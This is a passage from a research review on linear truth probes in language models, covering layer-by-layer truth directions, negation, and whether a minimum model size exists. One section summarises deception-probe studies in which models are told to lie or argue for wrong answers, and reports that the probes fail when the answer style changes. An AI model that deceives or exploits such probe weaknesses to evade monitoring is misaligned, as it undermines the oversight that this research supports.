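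Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes can fail on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers, and trained them on affirmative statements about six topics. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on a held-out set of scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts. About half of the negated statements were true, so a badly placed cut-off alone could not have pulled accuracy below about 50%. The probes must have scored many false statements higher than true ones. Adding the affirmative facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

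These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that later layers simply fix the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60, where one would expect aligned axes based on the plots for LLaMA-2-13B. Several things could explain the difference. Their probes were small neural networks with hidden layers, which can fit the training topics in more ways than a linear probe can. Their statements were also more varied than a fixed template about cities. And the last layers of a model prepare its next-token prediction, which may make word associations prominent again. Their study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that probing late layers doesn't guarantee finding a general truth direction.

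### Nine tasks, probed at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they did not have to choose a layer. They did this for nine tasks and repeated the sweep on three other models. Each probe uses the activation at the full stop, and the model receives the statement without any instruction (the researchers tested instructions separately). The six factual tasks all rely on knowing where cities are, so a harder task requires more steps but not rarer facts.

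| Task | What it requires | Example | Items | Truth direction's share of variance, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | 1,594 | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact and "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 1,594 | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts and "and" | A claim that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 | 29.3% |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 2,000 | 3.3% |
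| F4 | Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | 2,000 | 1.1% |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: ..." | 2,000 | 1.1% |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | 1,000 | 0.7% |
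| A3 | Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | 1,000 | 0.5% |

False equations are off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate of the answer will often not reveal that they are false. The last column gives the fraction of all variation in the activations that lies along the truth direction. This fraction is small for every arithmetic task, including A1, where probes do well at that layer, so a plot of the main principal components could easily fail to show the truth direction.

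On simple facts (F0), probes were close to perfect from layer 4 onwards. They were also almost perfect in the early to middle layers on negated facts, conjunctions and counting over two cities, as long as they were trained on the same task. Arithmetic became readable in much later layers. The AUROC for one-step sums was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and kept rising into the late layers. Counting over five or six cities also became readable in late layers.

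The two-city counting task behaved like the factual ones, probably because the model can solve it without counting. To check "exactly 2 of the following", it only has to confirm that both cities are in the country, as it would for a statement with "and". Poulis and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the list. The AUROC was about 1 with two cities, dropped with three, and changed little more with four and five, ending at about 0.8. So the difficulty seems to come from having to count rather than from the length of the list.

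The researchers did not check whether the model itself could answer these questions, which limits what we can conclude from the drop. A model that can't count the cities in one forward pass has no correct representation of the statement's truth, linear or otherwise, for a probe to find. Harder statements are also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

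For tasks F0 to F3, probes from early layers point in different directions from one another. This changes sharply in the middle of the model, and probes from later layers point in mostly similar directions. For arithmetic and real counting, the directions converge much less.

How well probes transfer to other tasks also depends on the layer. At layer 25, probes trained on simple facts worked well on negations and conjunctions. Probes trained on one-step sums separated true from false on tasks F0 to F2 with an average AUROC of 0.96, even though sums and city statements have almost nothing in common as text. But probes trained on two-city counting scored just 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the five-city version itself. Probes trained on one-step sums got much worse on two-step sums and worse again on three-step ones. The direction these probes find in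 late layers covers both arithmetic and geography but does not extend to statements that require several intermediate results.

### How the two directions change places

At layers 4 to 10, the probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on simple facts but had AUROCs near 0 on negated ones. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along $t_P$ and $t_G$ at each layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 0.38 of it and $t_G$ for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was shrinking.

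They conclude that the two-dimensional picture in *Truth is Universal* captures a moment of transition and is not a fixed property of how models represent truth. This is convincing for Llama-3.1-8B. *Truth is Universal* picks its layer by how far apart true and false activations are relative to their scatter, which may even favour such moments. Under its formula, the squared separation, averaged over an affirmative dataset and its negation, is proportional to

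$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|t_G+t_P\|^2 + \|t_G-t_P\|^2\right) = \|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2$$

This is largest where the two directions are strong together, which could easily be a layer where one is weakening and the other is strengthening. A researcher who wants the most general truth direction should look for a layer where $t_G$ is large and $t_P$ is small, which may be a later one.

Suppose a researcher trains a mass-mean probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities. The researcher then tests each probe on two negated statements, "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true, and "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false, to see which one scores higher.

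In the first three layers, the probe isn't yet reliable even on affirmative statements, so its scores on these two mean little.

At layer 7, the activation for the Australia sentence is roughly $\mu + t_G - t_P$, where $\mu$ is the average for negated statements. It contains a strong signal that Paris and Australia do not belong together and a weak one that the statement is true. In the probe's training data, a mismatch always meant a false statement. The probe therefore ranks the Australia sentence below the France one, which is backwards. The size of the effect follows from the variance shares, if one treats them as squared lengths and assumes that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the affirmative and negated axes is then

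$$\frac{0.10 - 0.38}{0.10 + 0.38} \approx -0.58$$

which is an angle of about 126 degrees.

At layer 12, the shares are equal, so the axes are roughly at right angles (cosine about 0). The probe should give the two sentences similar scores, with small accidental differences determining which scores higher. By layer 16, $t_G$ is the stronger of the two, and the Australia sentence should score higher. At layer 25, probes trained on affirmative statements rank negated ones well.

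The probe's ranking of the two sentences is more informative here than its verdict on either one alone. The word "not" shifts the activations of all negated sentences together, so both sentences might fall on the same side of the probe's cut-off even when their order is right. The cut-off can also fail on sentences without "not". At layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B, the classifier in *Truth is Universal* labelled about 200 false affirmative city statements as true and made no errors on the true ones, even though the AUROC along $t_G$ was 1.0.

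Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, also compared the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that accuracy peaked later. They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together, held out whole topics for testing, and got the best accuracy near layer 14. When they tested the same probes on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on assorted claims, the peak was near layer 16. These probes had to work on unfamiliar topics and both polarities, which would explain why layer 4 was not enough.

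The comparison isn't exact, because Long and colleagues asked the model to answer "True" or "False" and trained the probes to predict its answer. With a neutral prompt, the model answered correctly for about 97% of affirmative and 94% of negated statements, so for those its answer is a good stand-in for the truth. It answered correctly for only 53% of "or" statements, so the peak at layer 16 partly reflects how well the probes predict wrong answers.

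### Why "not" takes so many layers

The delay could occur because a model takes time to combine "not" with the fact it applies to. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the base model Llama-3.1-8B, using 648 pairs of prompts. In a typical negated prompt, the model had to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly whether "not" had come before "amphibian", using the activation over the word's last token. But the model computed what the negation implied mostly around layer 14, where attention brought a representation of the negated concept to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", for example, the attention output promoted the word "solid". When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention around that layer, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.

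This schedule fits the probe results closely. In layers 4 to 10, "not" is present but the association between city and country dominates, and the general truth direction catches up at about the depth where the model builds negated meanings. The match is only suggestive, because the model has to complete these prompts, which are neither true nor false themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also found that some attention around layer 17 promotes the answer that would be right without "not". The model chose the right completion for 95.2% of prompts without "not" but only 50.5% of prompts with it. Disabling attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the prompts with "not" to 67.8%.

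So a model can represent a negated fact correctly in its middle layers and still answer badly. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, probes two-thirds of the way through the network perfectly separated true from false negated statements about geography, but the model's answers tended to rank them backwards. Probes on the base version of OLMo 2 were also perfect, but its answers were only weakly related to the truth. If word associations can take over again near the output, that might also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann found reversed rankings so late in LLaMA-30B, though none of these studies tested that model's late layers for this effect.

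### Do size and depth do the same work?

The change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B resembles the change across model sizes, where number comparisons separate in opposite directions at 13B and in the same direction at 70B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a single model may develop more general abstractions as it processes a statement, just as larger models develop more general abstractions than smaller ones.

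A stronger conjecture is that increasing model size has the same effect as moving to a later layer. Every model would go through the same stages, from surface features to associations to truth, but small models would stop at a stage that large ones pass. This would explain the patterns across both model size and layer depth with one mechanism. LLaMA-2 models also get deeper as they get larger, with 32, 40 and 80 layers, so the larger ones have more layers in which to reach the later stages.

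The parallel draws on different datasets, though, since the sequence over layers comes from cities and the sequence over sizes comes from numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the axes for cities and negated cities eventually line up, while those for number comparisons are opposite in the plot from layer 15. So a model can have reached a common direction for one pair of datasets and not for another. Plotting the number comparisons in 13B's later layers would show whether their axes eventually line up, as they do in 70B, or stay opposite to the end.

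More specifically, the conjecture implies that in a model that stops too early, a probe trained on affirmative statements should fail on negated ones at every layer, including the last. A small model in which the probe works on negated statements at some layer would be evidence against the conjecture. Poulis and colleagues report good transfer among the simple factual tasks even in their smallest model, which has 2.1 billion parameters.

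Small models may reach the same stage as larger ones, but in later layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares a model's truth direction for statements on their own with its direction for the same statements after added context. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in early layers and then move closer together. They are closest near layer 15 in the LLaMA and Mistral models, but at layers 20 to 25 in the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models. This pattern would be expected if small models reached the same stage later, though the evidence is indirect because adding context is different from negating a statement.

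Research on model depth also gives little support to the idea that extra layers add new stages of computation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps to predict the activations of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower, independently trained one. The predictions worked best between layers at the same relative depth. If the deep model had used its last layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have had no good match in the shallow model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers.

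Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the layer where a model switches from mostly erasing existing features to mostly strengthening them. On a test of everyday language understanding, this layer was 58% to 69% of the way through the instruction-tuned models, with no steady trend with model size.

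These two studies describe most of a model's computation, but truth may be a very small part of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth direction at layer 25 accounts for about 1% of the variance for one-step sums. A linear map could predict the other 99% well and still miss a truth feature that only the larger model has. The results make the conjecture less plausible as a general account of depth, but they don't rule it out for truth.

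An effect of size at fixed depth would also count against the conjecture. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, so if truth directions were clearly more general in the 7B model, the number of layers could not be the reason, and width or training would be better candidates. LLaMA-3-8B is smaller and shallower than LLaMA-2-13B, yet *Truth is Universal* found that in LLaMA-3-8B, true and false statements separate along $t_G$ and not along $t_P$, for both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. That looks more like the 70B plot than the 13B one. However, the paper projected the statements onto two directions learned from other topics, which could hide a third direction along which the number comparisons are still opposed.

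The most direct test would be to plot the shares of $t_G$ and $t_P$ at every layer for several model sizes in one family. If small models stop early, the curve for $t_P$ should stay above the curve for $t_G$ through their last layer. If they are only slower, the two curves should cross in every model, but at a greater relative depth in the small ones.

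## Is there a size below which truth is not linearly encoded?

Marks and Tegmark's phrase "at sufficient scale" implies a minimum size, but they did not specify one, and their results do not support a single threshold. Some kinds of transfer were still poor in their largest model. According to figures that *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) quotes from their study, a mass-mean probe trained on "larger than" statements had an accuracy of 0.07 on "smaller than" statements at 13B and only 0.55 at 70B.

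A strict threshold would be a model size below which probes stay at chance however well researchers train them. The claim that such a threshold exists is much stronger than the claim that probes do worse on small models. Testing it requires models well below 7B parameters, and the result could differ depending on whether the probes target the truth of statements, the correctness of a model's own answers, or deception.

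### True and false statements in small models

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the widest comparison of sizes. It probes 20 base models from five families, including seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The true statements are facts from Wikidata, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". Each false version replaces the answer with one that is true of someone else, in this case "United States Marine Corps".

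Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labeled examples, the error fell from 0.18 for the 0.5B model to 0.056 for the 72B model. All seven models lie within 0.012 of the curve

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. The curve has no kink, and the smallest model is already far from guessing, with an AUROC of 0.82. Extended downwards, the curve reaches 0.5 at about 4 million parameters. Nobody should trust an extrapolation that long, but it does show how little these data suggest a minimum anywhere near 7B.

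The error also follows a smooth curve in each of the other four families, but the rate of improvement differs. Doubling the model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. The probe behind these figures reads every layer and every token, so it could be combining small pieces of information from across the network. Wu and Wei therefore also trained a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, and its errors fit curves of the same form about as closely.

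Small models do need many more labels, and this can create the appearance of a threshold. Wu and Wei describe a probe trained on $D$ labels by

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}$$

where $D_0$ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway from guessing to its best possible score. For the all-layer probe, $D_0$ is 8,200 for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labeled statements. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.54 for the small model and 0.86 for the large one, so the researcher might well conclude that the small model does not represent truth. With a million labels, the same two models score 0.82 and 0.94.

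This problem is less serious with easier statements or simpler probes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used only 250 pairs of statements, each pair differing in one word, and still found a clear signal in a 0.5B model. The pairs come from CounterFact, a collection of assorted facts that Marks and Tegmark also used. The table shows nine of the 14 models. "Facts recalled" is the share of 200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

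| Model | Parameters | Facts recalled | Linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 28% | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 32% | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 38% | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 36% | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 42% | 0.903 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 31% | 0.831 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 33% | 0.644 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 36% | 0.875 |
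| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 38% | 0.759 |

Within the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, the larger model always scores higher. Across families, size is a poor guide. OLMo-2-1B is far behind two other models of about its size, and phi-2 does no better than a model with less than a fifth of its parameters. Recall does not explain these cases either, since phi-2 recalls as many facts as Qwen2.5-3B. (Vicidomini warns that recall rates are not strictly comparable across families, because models differ in how they break up text and complete sentences.)

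A probe's score depends heavily on which facts are tested. On 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, the probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.989, compared with 0.854 on CounterFact. A modest score for a small model on obscure facts may therefore mean that the model doesn't know the facts, not that it represents truth poorly.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about a fifth of the parameters of the smallest model Marks and Tegmark studied, also has a truth direction that works on both affirmative and negated statements. A direction derived from affirmative facts scored 0.079 on negated ones, almost perfectly backwards, but the general direction $t_G$ scored 0.954. Poulis and colleagues found linear truth directions for most of their tasks in models with about 2B parameters or more.

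### Do small models use the direction?

A direction that a probe can read might still have no effect on a small model's answers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Directions to Cones* by intervening on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. They asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They looked for directions that change the answer from "No" to "Yes" when added to the activations of false statements, and from "Yes" to "No" when removed from those of true ones.

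Yu and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that smaller models switch their answers less often and that truth-related directions separate less clearly in these models' plots. They suggest that an abstract representation of truth may emerge more clearly with scale. That passage describes the models as having 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but their results cover 2 to 14 billion. They show plots only for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so the plots cannot support a comparison with the smallest models.

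The switching rates are more informative, and they do not show a threshold for a single direction. One direction switched 98.6% of answers in Qwen2.5-3B and 100% in the other four models, including Gemma-2-2B. Size made a difference only when Yu and colleagues searched for sets of two to five perpendicular directions such that any mixture of them with positive weights would also switch answers. They call the set of all such mixtures a cone. In the 7B, 9B and 14B models, random mixtures switched at least 91.2% of answers for every number of directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, they switched only 45.1% to 78.9%. In Gemma-2-2B, they switched 100% with two directions but only 27.1% with five.

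The larger models thus have more separate directions that can change the answer, possibly because their wider residual streams have more room for them. Some of these may not be truth directions. The search rewards any direction that produces "Yes" when added and "No" when removed, and a direction for agreeing with the user would do both. The results show that a 2B model's answers are easy to steer, but they are weaker evidence about how it represents truth.

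### Deception probes from 1B to 27B

The result that looks most like a threshold comes from *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), which studied deception in six models based on Qwen2.5. Four are instruction-tuned, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two are DeepSeek versions further trained for reasoning, with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model was asked to argue persuasively for a given option in two-option questions adapted from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Arguments for wrong options counted as deceptive. The study then tested whether a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the argument could distinguish these from arguments for right options.

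Boxo and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy was at chance for 1.5B models, 70% to 80% for models above 7B, and over 90% for the reasoning versions of the larger models. The caption of their plot gives slightly different figures: under 0.7 for models below 3B, 0.8 for the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and 0.9 for the 7B reasoning model. In both, most of the improvement comes between 1.5B and 7B. Training evidently matters as well as size, since the two 7B models differ by about ten points, while doubling the size from 7B to 14B seems to have added little.

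Another, simpler explanation for the failure at 1.5B is that the model may lack the knowledge to answer the exam questions. Right and wrong options get the same prompt, which instructs the model to be persuasive whether or not the argument is accurate, so the probe can detect deception only if the model represents which option is right. The probe scored at chance, but it might do much better on questions that the small model can answer.

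The small models also followed the instructions less well. Boxo and colleagues' checks classified 66.5% of the 1.5B Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14B model's. The researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the prompt, but any filtering mistakes would probably have affected the small models most.

They also counted the directions that carry the signal by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, training another on what was left, and repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 7B DeepSeek and 14B Qwen models. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the larger models have both more of these directions and wider residual streams.

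In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found almost no effect of model size when the test answers resembled the training answers. Kumar used system prompts to tell instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. At the best layer, probes had an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000 in every model. On two other datasets, one of roleplay and one of answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.98 at every size.

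Probes on larger models were, however, more vulnerable to changes in the style of the answers, such as a switch to pirate talk or sarcasm, and those on the 27B model fell to chance. Probes trained on several styles averaged an AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles for both the 4B and 27B models, so Kumar attributes the weakness to narrow training data. Kumar also concludes that different types of deception have less in common in larger models.

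The probes on factual questions may be detecting the system prompt rather than the deception. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may have been correct, because the model failed to lie when told to. In the 4B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.999 for these correct answers and 0.998 for successful lies, so it seems to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it. Even a 1B model can represent such an instruction, which probably makes this test too easy to reveal a size threshold. Boxo and colleagues' test, by contrast, requires knowledge that small models may not have.

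### How a falling baseline can look like growth

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) probed four models from EleutherAI's Pythia suite, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their probe reads the activation at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and predicts whether the model will recall the answer correctly.

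The labels come from the model's own predictions. Tamoyan and colleagues count a fact as "known" if more of the answer's tokens are among the model's 500 likeliest predictions than in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if it is the other way round. They report how far the probe's accuracy exceeds a baseline:

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
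| Pythia-70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |

The probe's accuracy is lower at 12B than at 70M. Its gain over the baseline rises with each increase in model size only because the baseline falls faster than the accuracy does. Tamoyan and colleagues, however, take the rising gain as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations.

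The baseline's values match the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, which in the Pythia models is "forgotten". The baseline falls with model size because larger models have fewer facts in that class. If 82% of the facts are "forgotten", the guess is right 82% of the time, and a perfect probe can gain only 18 points. At 12B, 67% are "forgotten", so a perfect probe could gain 33 points.

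The change in class balance could account for most of the apparent growth in gain between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B. Suppose a hypothetical probe's scores for known and forgotten facts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.84, and that the probe uses the best possible cut-off. If 80.3% of the facts are forgotten, as for Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy is about 0.84 and its gain is 0.04. If 67.4% are forgotten, as for Pythia-12B, its accuracy drops to 0.79 but its gain rises to 0.11, even though it separates the two classes equally well in both cases. The real gains were 0.028 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.120 for Pythia-12B.

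Two Gemma 2 models show the opposite trend for the same reason. From the 2B model to the 9B model, the gain falls from 0.311 to 0.265, while the AUROC rises slightly from 0.896 to 0.903. The classes are almost perfectly balanced for the 2B model, with a baseline of 0.509, but less so for the 9B model, whose baseline is 0.564. Measured by gain, the signal weakens with size in Gemma and strengthens in Pythia, but the AUROC hardly changes with size in either family from 1.4B upwards.

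AUROC rises from 0.551 at 70M parameters to 0.842 at 1.4B, and the choice of metric does not explain this jump. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that the signal needs a minimum model size, and their result is the best evidence for any kind of threshold. But they tested only one model below the supposed threshold, and the next is 20 times larger. They did not test the Pythia models in between, so AUROC could just as well rise gradually.

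The labels are also less meaningful for the smallest model. A model that knows almost no facts may still have a correct answer among its 500 likeliest tokens because the word is common. A probe could fail on such labels because they reflect little real knowledge. Using the same very common facts for every model would help separate these explanations.

### How one layer can be enough

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that one layer can be enough for a network to represent truth linearly. Their model has a single attention layer with one head, followed by layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length.

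Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. So if the first attribute is wrong, the second is probably wrong too.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that ordinary text has the same property, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Their evidence comes from news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Events that certainly did not happen made up 2.09% of the total, and pairs of them occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance.

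This gives the model a reason to keep track of truth even though its only task is to predict the next token. If it detects that the first attribute is wrong, it can avoid betting on the correct second one. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction loss on the last token by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

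Training then goes through two phases. In the main experiment, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true examples, the model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first half. A linear separation between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first half.

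Ravfogel and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the simplified version shows how memorized facts can turn into a truth direction. After "France Paris", the layer adds Paris, the expected attribute of "France", and subtracts France. It also adds France, the subject "Paris" belongs to, and subtracts Paris. These contributions cancel if they are equally strong. After "France Rome", the layer adds Paris and Italy and subtracts France and Rome, so nothing cancels. False examples therefore have longer vectors than true ones.

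A linear probe cannot use this difference in length yet. Adding the vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" gives the same total as adding those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", because both pairs contain the same four tokens. Any linear probe must therefore give the two true examples the same average score as the two false ones, so it cannot rank both true examples above both false ones.

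Layer normalization removes this obstacle by dividing each vector by its length. Every vector contains a component of size 1 that marks the token's position, regardless of truth. If all the contributions above have strength 1, a true example's vector has length $\sqrt{2}$ and a false one's has length $\sqrt{3}$. After normalization, the position component is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ in true examples and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ in false ones, so a flat boundary at 0.64 separates them perfectly.

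When the first half is true, as in "France Paris Italy", the same division is by a smaller number. This leaves larger scores for the possible next tokens, so the model predicts Rome more confidently. After a false first half, the scores are smaller, and the attributes of the first and second subjects tie. The model therefore spreads its probability more evenly, which is appropriate because the next attribute is probably random. In the fully trained model, too, probes did no better than guessing the majority class before normalization but could separate true from false after it.

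Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers on English sentences from CounterFact, one relation at a time, pairing each sentence with another of the same truth value. Like the toy model, these models memorized the facts first and separated true from false later.

The pretrained model Llama-3-8B behaves in some of the ways the theory predicts. On sentences about which language a person speaks, a linear classifier separated true from false with over 95% accuracy throughout the middle and late layers. Putting false sentences before the test sentence reduced the model's probability of completing it correctly, by a factor of about 4.6 in one comparison. Adding the difference between the mean true and mean false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

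### What the toy model says about minimum size

The toy model shows that linear truth encoding does not, in principle, require depth or billions of parameters. Having too few layers therefore can't by itself explain why a pretrained model with dozens of layers lacks a truth direction. The model may not have memorized the facts, or tracking truth may have helped too little in predicting its training data.

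Ravfogel and colleagues found one sign of a minimum size. When they varied the number of facts and the width of the residual stream, the separation appeared in every case except at a width of 32. Even the smallest Pythia model is many times wider than that, though it also has far more to represent than one kind of fact. The separation also never appeared during training in the fully trained version when every training example was true.

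However, the direction in the toy model is a very limited kind of truth direction. "True" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject, so the direction could equally well represent close association, as $t_P$ seems to in larger models. The data contain no negation, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave transfer between relations to future work. One layer is enough to separate familiar pairings from unfamiliar ones, but these experiments do not test whether it is enough for a direction that also works on "The city of Paris is not in France."

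### Size or amount of training?

Checkpoints, a model's saved states from successive points in pretraining, let researchers vary the amount of training while keeping the model's size fixed. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) notes that Pythia models of every size saw the same text in the same order. This makes Pythia well suited to comparisons by size as well as by amount of training.

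Ravfogel and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training. They gave it groups of four statements in which the earlier ones were either all true or all false, and trained a probe to tell which. The second column shows how often the model's top prediction correctly completed the final statement.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
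| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The score of 0.383 for an untrained model suggests these measurements are quite noisy, but the rise to 0.831 is much too large to be noise. Size is not sufficient, since a model with 6.9 billion parameters has no usable signal after 1,000 steps, when it has learned almost no facts. Recall and separation mostly rise together, unlike in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. They also found no evidence that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore develop a truth direction differently from the toy model.

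Tamoyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B for their "known or forgotten" label. The probe was no better than the baseline before training, then improved quickly on its training facts and more slowly on held-out ones.

Each of these checkpoint series follows one model, so neither shows whether a larger model would do better at the same stage of training. The finished Pythia models allow a better comparison of sizes. They were all trained on the same text, so differences in training data cannot explain the jump in AUROC between 70M and 1.4B for "known or forgotten" facts. Increasing size alone from 1.4B to 12B adds almost nothing to AUROC.

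### No threshold shared by families and labels

No single threshold fits all the evidence, because the smallest size with a clear signal depends on the label. For statement truth, it is 0.5B parameters or lower, so 7B is clearly too high a threshold for simple statements. For whether a model will recall a fact, it is between 70M and 1.4B. For deception, it is between 1.5B and 7B in Boxo and colleagues' experiment and at most 1B in Kumar's. Model family also matters: even for statement truth, signals in models of about 1B range from weak to fairly strong.

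A separate threshold for each fact would fit the evidence better than a single threshold for the whole model. A model has to learn a fact before it can represent whether a statement about it is true, and larger or longer-trained models learn rarer facts. On a test that mixes common and obscure facts, a few more would become readable with each increase in size, so the average would improve smoothly, as it does in Wu and Wei's data. On a test with questions of about equal difficulty, many facts could become readable at around the same size, which might look like the jump that Boxo and colleagues found. This account is incomplete because it doesn't explain why phi-2 recalls as many facts as Qwen2.5-3B but has a much weaker truth signal.

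There could still be a minimum size for even the simplest facts, but it would have to be below 0.5B, where these studies did not measure statement truth in pretrained models. Researchers could look for it in the smallest Pythia models, using facts that every model in the suite can complete and enough labels for the small ones. A real threshold would appear as an AUROC that stays near 0.5 up to some size and then rises sharply.

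## Do truth directions cover more kinds of statement in larger models?

Truth directions cover negated and combined statements more reliably in the more capable Llama models, but there is little evidence that they extend to other kinds of statement as models grow. Some models with about 2 billion parameters have directions that work across simple facts. In both small and large models, the directions fail to transfer to counting tasks, to sycophantic answers, or from one kind of deception to another.

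### Negated statements in eight Llama models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which compares eight Llama models, provides the best evidence that truth directions cover more kinds of statement in larger models. It trains four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic, then tests them on the same statements negated with "not". The six topics are animals, cities, chemical symbols, inventors' home countries, Spanish translations and assorted scientific facts. It counts a topic as a success if the AUROC on the negated statements is above 0.5.

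| Model | Layer probed (base version) | Relative depth | Topics that transferred, base | Topics that transferred, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 of 40 | 0.33 | 4 | 4 |
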